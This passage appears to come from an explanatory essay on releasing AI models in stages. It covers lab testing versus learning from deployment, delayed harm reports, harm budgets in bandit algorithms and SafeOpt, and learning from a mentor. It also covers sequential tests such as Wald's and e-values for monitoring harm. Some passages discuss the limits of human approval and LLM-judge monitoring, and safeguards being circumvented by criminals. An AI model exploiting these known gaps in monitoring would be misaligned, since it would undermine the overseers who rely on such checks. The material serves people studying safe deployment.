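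Because a successor will replace any one model within a year or so, decades of delay aren't a sensible guide to releasing it. The order of adoption matters more, as does the finding that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. That finding is one argument for a regulator to limit how fast firms adopt.

### How people learn about each harm

Gans recommends speed and Acemoglu and Lensman recommend patience, and most of the disagreement comes from a single assumption. Gans shows this by putting their kind of learning, which he calls "lab learning", into his own two-period model. (The broader term is learning by waiting, since the evidence comes with time or laboratory work and without wider use.)

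Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but the evidence now comes from a laboratory that has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful technology during the first period. At a 15% prior with irreversible adoption, the planner should release nothing in the first period, compared with 73% under learning by doing. At a 25% prior with reversible adoption, the planner should go from full release to none. The planner's beliefs and the stakes in each case are the same as under learning by doing, so the difference comes entirely from the source of the evidence.

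A planner may be able to learn from both laboratory tests and release. At the 25% prior, with reversible adoption, it is better to wait for the test results if the tests would catch more than about 72% of harmful technologies, and otherwise to release at once. So a developer who justifies an early release on the grounds that it will be informative ought to say what share of harmful technologies its own tests would miss.

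Gans thinks laboratory evidence is reliable when a process works the same way outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs or building materials, but much less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

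Some harms appear only after people have used a model for a long time. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers whose output rises as soon as they use AI but who may then build expertise more slowly. A three-month trial would probably detect the gain in output but miss the effect on expertise.

A rough sorting of AI harms might look like this:

| Harm | What reveals it | Does withdrawing the model stop it? |
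|---|---|---|
| Help with making a weapon | Mostly laboratory tests, since use reveals it only through an attempt | No, people keep what they have learned |
| Help with breaking into computers | Tests show the ability, use shows how often criminals exploit it | Mostly, if the developer hosts the model |
| Wrong medical advice | Tests show the errors, use shows whether people act on them | Yes, for new cases |
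| Misinformation | Use by many people | Partly |
| Damage to schooling | Use, for at least a school year | Perhaps not |
| Loss of workers' skills | Use, for several years | Slowly at best |

The case for laboratory work before any release is very strong for weapons, because the harm is irreversible and learning about it from use means waiting for someone to try to cause it. Wrong medical advice is closer to Gans's reversible case, at least once tests have ruled out the worst errors.

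Schooling is a harder case, and both sides use it as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans points out that researchers can't observe chatbots' longer-term effects on schooling in a laboratory. If both are right, schooling belongs in the irreversible column of the earlier table, where a partial release is often best. Releasing a chatbot to some schools first also lets researchers compare them with the remaining schools, an advantage that neither paper's model includes.

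That points to a weakness in the case for learning by doing. Gans assumes that full use is certain to reveal the harm, but a harm that can be discovered only through use may still go undetected. A chatbot might reach hundreds of millions of people without anyone being able to say whether it had made them worse informed. If no one is measuring the harm, a wide release reveals little about it, and the argument for releasing quickly in order to learn fails.

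Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn about misuse or safe use, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. In a model that combined their differing sectors with Gans's learning by doing, the best policy would probably be to start in the sectors where the damage is small and the lessons carry over to the others.

### Harm that comes to light late

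Starting with few users makes sense even when a release is fully reversible, if news of harm is slow to arrive. Suppose a model injures one in every 100,000 users each day, and the developer learns of each injury 30 days later. During those 30 days, the model injures about 3,000 people if it has 10 million users, but about 3 if it has 10,000.

The larger release isn't much quicker at revealing the problem, either:

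| Users | Average wait for the first injury | Average wait until the developer knows | Further injuries during the 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 days | 130 days | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 40 days | 3 |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 31 days | 30 |
| 10 million | 14 minutes | 30 days | 3,000 |

Releasing to 10 million users instead of 10,000 brings the first report of an injury only ten days sooner, and a thousand times as many people are injured before it arrives. The breakdown model has no delay between an injury and its report, so both releases would end after a single injury. With a delay, adding users speeds up learning only until the wait for the first injury is short compared with the delay, which in this example happens at a few thousand users.

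If the model is safe, starting small delays its benefits for most people. To have a 95% chance of hearing about an injury this rare, the developer needs about 300,000 user-days and then 30 more days for the report to arrive. This takes 60 days with 10,000 users and 33 days with 100,000. Meanwhile, almost 10 million people go without the model. That delay would be worthwhile to catch a harm as serious as death, but not one as minor as a wrong restaurant booking.

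The developer can also shorten the delay before injuries are reported. If reports took 3 days instead of 30, a release to 10 million users would injure about 300 people before the first report arrived, the same reduction as cutting the number of users tenfold. Nobody would have to go without the model, although the developer would have to pay for the monitoring. So a developer with fast and reliable reporting can reasonably release a model more widely than a developer without it could release an equally dangerous one.

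Reporting delays also make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If reports of harm take 30 days to arrive, 40 days without one is evidence about only the first 10 days of use. A developer who widens access after each quiet week is doing so before harms from that week could have been reported.

### Damage already on its way

Sometimes the harm itself is delayed, as well as the news of it. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who controls a level, such as the amount of carbon in the atmosphere or the number of people with an infection. Crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, but the catastrophe occurs only after a random delay, and the planner doesn't see the trigger. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who can still turn back after the first crack. If the ice then breaks, the damage depends on the distance to the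 shore.

Such a planner considers the "legacy of the past", the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The original examples are pandemics and climate change, but the same calculation applies to a model's release if the danger depends on how widely people use it. Suppose a developer widens access and estimates a 10% chance that this has set off a disaster, which would take six months on average to appear. After six months with no disaster and no further widening, the probability falls to 3.9%, and after a year it falls to 1.5%. The developer therefore learns about the risk by pausing at one level of access, which is a reason to release in steps with gaps between them.

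When the legacy is high, the planner should often retreat first and return later if pulling back would reduce the damage. In one of the paper's pandemic examples, which starts with 230 infections, the best policy is a complete lockdown, followed by a gradual return to 230 if nothing happens. The higher the initial legacy, the longer the lockdown lasts. Similarly, an AI company could be following a consistent plan if it reduced access to a hosted model after a rapid expansion, then restored it some months later without having found a fault.

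If pulling back would achieve little, a higher legacy makes the planner bolder. In another of the paper's examples, which puts more weight on the economy, the planner should stop at 50 infections if it is sure that no catastrophe has been triggered, but let the number rise to 110 if it is sure that one is coming, because it is better to enjoy the benefits while they last. This fatalism is rational within the model, but it would be a dangerous principle for a developer that has already published its weights, because the developer could use the risk it has already taken as an excuse to take another. It also requires confidence that nothing can reduce the damage, which developers will rarely have good grounds for.

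The legacy depends on both how far and how recently a developer expanded. Suppose two companies each have 10 million users and no accidents so far, and that reaching this size carried a 10% risk of disaster for both, with an average delay of six months before it happened. The probability that a disaster is on its way is now about 0.2% for a company that reached this size two years ago, but still 8.6% for one that reached it last month.

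## Exploring under a limit on harm

A developer who releases a model in steps still has to decide how many people each step should reach. One approach is to set a limit, before the release begins, on the total harm it may cause. The developer then releases each step to as many people as this harm budget permits. That number depends on how strict the developer intends the limit to be.

### Three kinds of limit

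Suppose the limit is 100 injuries. On the strictest reading, the number must never pass 100. On a looser one, it must stay within 100 with high probability, say 95%. Or the limit may apply only to the average over everything that might happen. These readings can give very different verdicts on the same release:

| Imaginary release | Average injuries | Average within 100? | Within 100 with 95% probability? | Never above 100? |
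|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to injure 90 people | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10% chance of injuring 500, otherwise nobody | 50 | Yes | No | No |
| 4% chance of injuring a million, otherwise nobody | 40,000 | No | Yes | No |

The release that might injure a million people passes the 95% test because the test doesn't account for how much harm occurs in the other 5% of cases. So a developer who worries about catastrophes shouldn't rely on a probability limit alone. A limit on average harm would rule out this release, but only if the developer has a decent estimate of how likely and how bad the worst outcome is, which a record of small incidents won't provide.

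### Keeping a share of the baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new designs for its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. An ordinary bandit algorithm could easily break this limit early on, because it experiments heavily before it knows what works. If μ₀ is the average payoff of the existing design and α the share of revenue the company can afford to lose, the limit is

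$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

The existing design earns slightly more than the limit requires, and the surplus becomes an allowance for experiments. If it earns an average of 0.5 per visitor and α is 10%, the limit requires only 0.45, so each visitor who sees it adds 0.05 to the allowance. A new design might earn nothing, so showing it to one visitor could use up 0.45 of the allowance. The company therefore has to show the existing design to nine visitors before it can try the new one on a tenth.

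Conservative UCB first picks the option with the highest plausible payoff. It then checks whether the allowance would stay above zero if the new options had the lowest payoffs that the evidence leaves plausible. If not, it uses the existing design for that round. As evidence accumulates, each trial uses up less of the allowance. Once the lowest plausible payoff of the new design reaches 0.3, a trial uses up only 0.15, which three visitors to the existing design make up for. Once it rises above 0.45, the limit no longer restricts the new design.

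Conservative UCB's caution adds only a nearly fixed amount to regret. A cruder method would build up enough reward to cover the worst possible run of experiments before starting any, which multiplies regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

In this form the limit holds with high probability. To make it hold on average instead, Wu and colleagues run the same algorithm over *n* rounds with a failure probability of 1/*n* and a slightly smaller α. Over 10,000 rounds, an α of 10% becomes 9.991%. The stricter limit makes up for the 1-in-10,000 chance that the estimates are badly wrong. This works only because the worst average payoff is zero. If it were a loss of a million, no small reduction in α would be enough.

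For an AI developer, the existing design would be the old model. The method then works only if the old model's payoff is well known or easy to learn, and if going back to the old model starts rebuilding the allowance at once. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have lasting effects, going back to the baseline may not rebuild the allowance immediately. The developer also has to check the limit continuously. In simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), an algorithm that had to meet the limit only at certain checkpoints broke it between them. A developer who reviews harms once a month could also break the limit between reviews.

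Conditions may also change during a release. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its caution to keep its rate of violations near a target. In a simulation with seasons, an agent with fixed caution did more harm than the adaptive one in summer and was so cautious in winter that it stalled.

A more basic problem with using these methods for injuries is that the permitted loss grows with time. A company that may lose 10% of its revenue can keep losing it forever, and a developer could allow more harm from the new model after a million good conversations with the old one. That is reasonable for revenue, but the good conversations do not help the people who get hurt. A harm budget that stays fixed however long the release lasts avoids this problem, but Wu and colleagues call the case of a fixed total allowance "trivially hard" because the learner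 may use up the allowance before it finds the best option.

### Expanding from what is known to be safe

A developer can also limit the harm from each choice instead of the running total. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for such problems. One of the paper's examples is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some settings help and others hurt. Every setting SafeOpt tries must score above a safety threshold *h*, although nobody knows the scores in advance.

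SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It also assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so that the scores of two settings never differ by more than *L* times the distance between them. If ℓ(*x*) is the lowest plausible score of a setting *x* already in the safe set, another setting *x′* counts as safe when

$$\ell(x) - L\cdot d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Suppose a developer is deciding how many hours an AI agent may work before a person checks on it. The safety score must not fall below 50, and the developer is confident that it falls by at most 10 points per extra hour. If tests at one hour show a score of at least 80, anything up to four hours is safe. If tests at four hours then show at least 75, the limit rises to six and a half hours, but if they show only 52, it rises to just four hours and twelve minutes. Early drug trials raise doses in a similar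 way.

SafeOpt tests settings that might enlarge the safe region or turn out to be the best, and it always picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, it never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can reach. But if an excellent setting lies beyond a wide band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never find it, and neither will any other method that must establish safety step by step from the same information.

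The guarantee also depends on calculating the range of plausible scores correctly. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of replaced the proper calculation with a rule of thumb, because the proper ranges tend to be so wide that they can prevent any exploration. When they ran SafeOpt with a common rule of thumb 10,000 times on a test problem, it broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs. They offer versions of the algorithm with sound guarantees, including one that needs only the maximum slope *L* and a limit on the measurement noise.

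A developer can usually name a safe starting point, such as the permissions that an earlier model had. The slope is much harder to justify. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a developer can't estimate it by experiment first, because those experiments would already have to be safe. Some AI harms may have no useful slope. A model that can almost write a working cyberattack is little use to a criminal, but a slightly better one might be very useful. SafeOpt therefore seems better suited to settings that a developer can change gradually, such as working hours or spending limits, than to new abilities.

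### A budget for a phased release

The phased-release algorithm of Li and colleagues sets a fixed limit on total harm, unlike conservative bandits and SafeOpt. The developer chooses a budget *B* for losses and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable probability of exceeding that budget over the whole release.

The algorithm first divides the tolerance among the stages. If Δₜ is the tolerance for stage *t*, the stages must satisfy

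$$(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)\cdots(1-\Delta_T) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The left side is the lowest possible probability of getting through every stage within the budget. If the developer tolerates a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, that allows a chance of about 2.5% at each of two stages, or 0.5% at each of ten. The developer doesn't need to know the number of stages in advance. With 3.1% for the first stage, 0.8% for the second, 0.3% for the third and so on, the total risk stays within 5% however long the release continues.

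Before each stage, the algorithm predicts the total loss for every possible group size and picks the largest group whose predicted loss is within that stage's tolerance. Nobody can see how the same user would have fared without the new version, so the algorithm estimates the loss by comparing users who have the new version with users who don't. The calculation is easier to follow if we assume that each user's loss can be observed directly.

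Take a budget of 100 and a 5% tolerance. The developer expects the new version to make no difference on average, but is unsure of the average effect by 0.1 per user, and individual outcomes vary by 1 (both are standard deviations). A group of *m* users is small enough if

$$1.645\sqrt{0.1^2m^2+1^2m} \le 100,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. The largest group is about 560 users.

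Of the two terms under the root, individual luck partly cancels out in a large group, but an error about the average does not, because a new version that is worse than expected is worse for everyone. If individual luck were the only source of uncertainty, the developer could start with about 3,700 users.

Suppose the first stage shows no effect and uses none of the budget. The uncertainty about the average then shrinks from 0.1 to 0.039, and the next group can have about 1,270 users. But this allows a 5% chance of exceeding the budget at each stage, so the chance of exceeding it at some point could be as high as 9.75%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% reduces the groups to about 464 and 965 users.

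The second group also depends on what happens to the first:

| Average result for the first 464 users | Budget left | Largest second group |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.05 each | 123 | 2,460 |
| No effect | 100 | 965 |
| Loss of 0.05 each | 77 | 470 |
| Loss of 0.1 each | 54 | 230 |
| Loss of 0.2 each | 7 | 8 |

A bad result uses up part of the budget and raises the expected loss for everyone who joins later. The size of the first group depends only on the developer's prior. If the developer's uncertainty about the average effect were 1 per user instead of 0.1, the first group would have about 50 people.

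In the published version of *Balance Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated ten-stage releases with 500 users available at each stage and a tolerance of 5%. Losses exceeded the budget in only 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, even when the outcomes didn't follow a bell curve. But when the new version got worse at every stage, losses exceeded the budget in 18.3% of runs. The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so its predictions always lag when outcomes are getting worse. That is a serious weakness for AI models, because criminals may find and share a way around a model's safeguards, and the harm per user could then jump from one week to the next.

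Holding back part of the budget can help. Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated a feature that starts out harmful and improves as its developers fix it. When they capped losses at 400 out of a budget of 500 for the first five stages, the later stages could expand faster. An AI developer might instead hold back a reserve because some of the harm from earlier stages will not have come to light yet.

The algorithm would need further changes before it could manage a harm budget for AI. It counts net losses, so the gain in the top row of the table adds to the budget. If a medical chatbot helps a thousand people and injures ten, the net result might look excellent, and the algorithm would speed up the release. A developer who wants to limit injuries should count only injuries. The algorithm also stops once half the users have the new version, because an even split gives the clearest comparison, so it doesn't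 cover the release to the other half. It doesn't account for harms that spread between users either.

The assumption that outcomes follow a bell curve matters too. The fat-tailed outcomes in the simulations were mild compared with some AI harms. Suppose a model causes a loss of a million for one user in a million and no loss for anyone else. The average loss is then 1 per user, enough to use up a budget of 100 after 100 users. But the first 464 users would almost certainly have no losses, so the algorithm would expand the release.

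### Staged rollouts at Uber

According to Li and colleagues, many companies' guidelines for phased releases are ad hoc and qualitative. Zhao, Liu and Deb, then at Uber, described an earlier and simpler alternative in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019). Their system gives a new feature to a small share of users and widens access in stages, while a statistical test continuously checks for harm and can halt the rollout.

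They compare three ways of choosing the next stage. A time-based rule follows a fixed timetable, such as 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20% and 50%. A power-based rule picks a group just large enough to detect a problem of a given size. A risk-based rule resembles the method of Li and colleagues, since it picks the largest group that keeps the probability of exceeding a loss limit below a set level. Zhao and colleagues set that level at 10% and added an artificial fault to the feature. The loss then exceeded the limit in these shares of their tests:

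| Rule | Simulated data | Real data with an added fault |
|---|---|---|
| Slower timetable | 5% | 12% |
| Faster timetable | 9% | 22% |
| Power-based | 7% | 14% |
| Risk-based | 10% | 12% |

The risk-based rule came closest to the intended 10% on both kinds of data. In the simulations, it took an average of 47 hours to release harmless features to everyone, compared with 61 hours for the slower timetable. But it applies the full 10% separately at each stage, so it doesn't guarantee 10% for the whole release. In principle, five stages could add up to 41%. The continuous test presumably kept the actual figure much lower by halting most faulty releases early.

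The slower timetable did well considering that it ignores the evidence unless the test signals a problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a timetable in practice, partly because developers find it easy to understand and control. This seems sensible for features whose worst effect is a crashed app. The case for fixing the total allowed harm in advance is stronger for an AI model with more serious dangers, because a timetable doesn't track how much harm the developer has already accepted.

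### What is left of "never"

None of these methods can guarantee that a harm will never happen. Setting the tolerance to zero in the phased-release formula would require an infinite number of standard deviations, so no group would be small enough. SafeOpt comes closer, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and only if the developer is right about the slope.

A limit on harm can hold with certainty when something other than the model's good behaviour caps the damage. Wu and colleagues' second algorithm, designed for payoffs that an adversary might choose, checks before each experiment that the limit would still hold if the experiment earned nothing. Since payoffs can't be negative, the limit always holds. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also covers limits that must hold with certainty, in uses such as health care and investment, and assumes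 that the default option's payoff is a known constant.

A developer can sometimes create such a cap. If each user's AI agent can spend money only from a $50 prepaid card, 2,000 users can lose at most $100,000 through the agents' spending. This limit holds however badly the agents behave, so no one has to estimate how trustworthy they are. But a cap like this covers only the kind of damage it was built for, and it's hard to think of one for advice that helps somebody make a weapon.

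### Why trying everything ends in disaster

When a mistake is unrecoverable, even a modest-sounding goal can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. This is a weak sense of "optimal", because the agent only has to end up doing as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in, even if it has fallen into a trap.

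They prove that, with probability 1, every possible event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing most of its abilities. The theorem applies equally to other events, such as an accident that kills bystanders. Its one assumption about the world, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards forever.

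The proof starts with an agent that has tried something 100 times with bad results and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 101st attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent isn't optimal in that environment, and the guarantee covers every environment. To meet it, the agent must make the 101st attempt, then the 102nd, and so on without end. Even if each attempt carries only a small risk, one of them eventually ends in disaster.

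One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something huge.

A developer who reasons that it can't dismiss any use of a model until someone has tried it makes nearly the same mistake as one who promises to be optimal in every environment, which no AI company does. A child stays alive by being willing to leave some questions unanswered, even at the risk of missing something wonderful.

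An agent that weighs probabilities can do this. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the uncertain action once early on has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, even though the date may still come. The same reasoning could justify a developer in abandoning a risky use of its models without proof that the use is harmful, although whether it does depends on the prior.

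The theorem also requires the chance of disaster to stay above some fixed minimum at each opportunity. A developer who takes a 1% risk of an unrecoverable disaster with every new model will eventually cause one. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each model, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many models follow. So a developer can avoid disaster over a long series of risky releases only if the risk falls fast enough. Better safety methods might reduce the risk that quickly, but growing abilities increase it.

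### Asking for help

An agent can avoid trying dangerous things by learning about them from someone who already knows. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and could be an AI system that people already trust. For a developer, that suggests using an older model with a good record.

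They prefer that the mentor act rather than only approve or veto, because a person who would never carry out some complicated and dangerous series of actions might still fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it. This is a problem for the common setup where an AI agent suggests an action and a person clicks to approve it.

Mentee is an idealised agent that needs a prior over every environment a computer could simulate. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does not need such a prior. It keeps a collection of policies that the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks the mentor for help at random times, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in a similar enough situation. The algorithm gets no feedback on how close it came to a catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's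 choices.

Their guarantee depends on several premises, and each asks something of a developer:

- The mentor must almost always be safe. A mentor with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe leaves a risk of about 5%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application.
- Advice must carry over between similar situations. This resembles SafeOpt's assumption about slopes, and it fails in the same way if a small change in a request turns a harmless answer into a dangerous one.
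- The mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn, and the algorithm must know roughly what kind of rule it is. That may be true of a checklist for prescribing a drug, but it is less obviously true of an expert's judgement about which chemistry questions are suspicious.

Even if all of this is true, learning can be very slow. The guarantee weakens as the number of measurements needed to describe a situation grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas in the paper give these upper limits for a million decisions:

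| Measurements needed to describe a situation | Share of decisions that need the mentor | Added chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The algorithm may do better than these limits in practice. But describing a chatbot conversation probably takes far more than ten measurements, so the theorem offers very little assurance at that scale. It is more encouraging for narrow tasks, such as adjusting the dose of one drug based on a few test results.

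That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change its surroundings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can. If the agent has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar situations, its losses and its requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The agent needs no resets, so it can learn where some errors are permanent. This is an advance on the earlier result, which dealt mainly with avoiding catastrophe, but the agent still needs a mentor.

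Finding enough mentors is also a practical problem. If a model does a million tasks a day and asks for help with 1% of them, people have to answer 10,000 requests a day, and nearly every answer has to be safe.

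## Testing for harm while the release is under way

Uber's staged rollouts used a statistical test that checked continuously for harm and could halt a release at any time. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for continuous checking because it assumes that someone looks at the data only once, after collecting a planned amount.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the new model harms people no more often than the old one". The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A developer who tests once and raises the alarm if the p-value is below 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two models are equally safe. But the measured gap between them fluctuates randomly as data comes in, so each additional test raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

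The statistician Klim McPherson showed that looking at a medical trial's accumulating data ten times raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40%, but the increase is smaller here because each look includes the data from earlier looks. A hundred looks, or one a day for about three months, raise the rate to about 37%. Someone who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

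Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in the monitoring of language models. Many companies have one model, the "judge", score another model's answers, and investigate when the scores fall. Li re-ran a standard test after every new observation to check whether the judge still agreed with human raters as well as before. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant answers and 67% of runs on summaries. A test designed for continuous checking raised one in about 3% of runs.

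### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. The developer names an acceptable rate of harm, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. After *n* interactions with *k* harms, the test compares how well the two rates explain the record:

$$\Lambda_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

α is the tolerated chance of stopping an acceptable model, and β is the tolerated chance of passing an unacceptable one. The release stops when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, and the model passes when Λ falls to β/(1 − α). Between those thresholds, data collection continues.

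Suppose 1 harm in 10,000 interactions is acceptable and 3 in 10,000 is not, and the test may stop an acceptable release 5% of the time and pass an unacceptable one 5% of the time. The release then stops when the likelihood ratio Λ reaches 19 and passes when Λ falls to 1/19. Each harm multiplies Λ by 3, while each harmless interaction reduces it by 0.02%. With no harms, the release passes after about 14,700 interactions. Each harm adds about 5,500 more.

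| Harms so far | Stop if they all fall within the first | Otherwise, pass after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14,700 interactions |
| 1 | – | 20,200 |
| 2 | – | 25,700 |
| 3 | 1,760 interactions | 31,200 |
| 4 | 7,250 | 36,700 |
| 5 | 12,700 | 42,200 |

A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 52,000 interactions. Wald's test takes about 30,000 on average if the model is acceptable and 23,000 if it isn't. An unacceptable model therefore harms about 7 people before the test ends, compared with 16 in the fixed-size test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of the two named harm rates.

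The test is less reliable when the true rate of harm is between the two rates. If the true rate is 1.8 in 10,000, the test takes about 45,000 interactions on average and is about equally likely to reach either verdict. So a developer who would be unhappy with 2 harms in 10,000 shouldn't set *p*₁ at 3 in 10,000.

At a million interactions a day, the developer reaches 14,700 in about 20 minutes, but reports of harm can take longer to arrive. An interaction should therefore count as harmless only once a report would have had time to come in. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops a test for comparing two versions of a product when users join at different times and failures take time to appear. Its example is a software release that can make devices crash by gradually exhausting their memory.

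Wald's calculation also treats interactions as independent, but fifty harmful requests from one criminal in an afternoon aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence about the general rate of harm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the right unit for monitoring language models is a whole sequence of interactions rather than a single answer.

### Planned looks and error spending

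Medical researchers often look at the data only a few times, on a schedule fixed in advance, and set the threshold for each look accordingly. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Stuart Pocock's method also uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method requires overwhelming evidence at early looks and less at later ones.

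More generally, researchers can set a limit on the total probability of a false alarm and plan how much of it to use by the time a given share of the data is in. This method, called error spending, requires them to fix that plan in advance, but not the exact number or timing of the looks.

The protocol *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, spends the budget in two ways. It uses Pocock-type limits for harm and O'Brien-Fleming-type limits for benefit. The limits below are in standard errors, and each budget is 2.5% in one direction:

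| Share of the data | Limit for harm | Error spent so far | Limit for benefit | Error spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.37 | 0.9% | 4.33 | 0.0007% |
| 50% | 2.37 | 1.6% | 2.96 | 0.15% |
| 75% | 2.36 | 2.1% | 2.36 | 1.0% |

At the first look, the researchers would act on evidence of harm that chance alone would produce about once in 110 trials, compared with about once in 134,000 for evidence of benefit. According to the protocol, weaker evidence of harm is enough to stop because the trial isn't mainly meant to prove definitively that the drugs are harmful.

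Other trials apply the same strict thresholds whichever group is doing worse. *To continue or not to continue?*, on whether patients should stay on antipsychotic drugs after a first episode of psychosis, requires a p-value below 0.0021 at the first analysis, 0.0105 at the second and 0.025 at the last.

For an AI release, it makes more sense to use more of the allowed false-alarm probability in early tests for harm, since stopping early protects everyone who would have joined later. But dividing that probability across tests requires a planned total amount of data, and a release may have no planned end.

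### Evidence as winnings in a fair bet

Always-valid tests let people check the results as often as they like and stop at any time without invalidating the test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed p-values with this property. Much recent work instead uses e-values, which are easiest to understand as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model harms people in at most 1 in 10,000 interactions. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against this hypothesis. Each harm triples the gambler's money, and each harmless interaction reduces it by 0.02%. On average, the gambler breaks even if the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and loses money if it is lower. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the true rate is higher than 1 in 10,000.

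Ville's inequality makes this precise. If *W*ₙ is the gambler's money after *n* interactions, then under the null hypothesis

$$P\left(W_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

So the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who quit at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, and the bet would not be fair.

In this example, the winnings equal Wald's Λ. Three harms within the first 1,500 interactions would take them past $20, which is almost the same point at which Wald's test stops. The betting version is more flexible, because the gambler can change the stakes after every observation as long as each bet comes before the result. According to *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), averages of e-values are also e-values, and so are products of independent ones. Two hospitals with separate patients that had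 each turned $1 into $5 could therefore report $25 together, though neither had enough evidence alone.

The choice of test matters a great deal for rare harms. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose margin of error that allows continuous checking but doesn't take advantage of an event being rare. By its formula, a developer would need almost 40 million harmless interactions to certify a harm rate below 3 in 10,000. The test suits common failures, such as wrong answers, much better than rare ones, such as injuries.

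Bayesian methods also allow continuous checking. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) proves that Bayesian tests remain valid under continuous monitoring if the stopping rule is proper. If the priors are right and a developer stops every release whose posterior probability of danger reaches 90%, then on average at least 90% of the stopped releases will be dangerous. Ville's guarantee doesn't need a prior, which is an advantage when developers and regulators disagree about how dangerous a model is likely to be.

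### Monitoring language models

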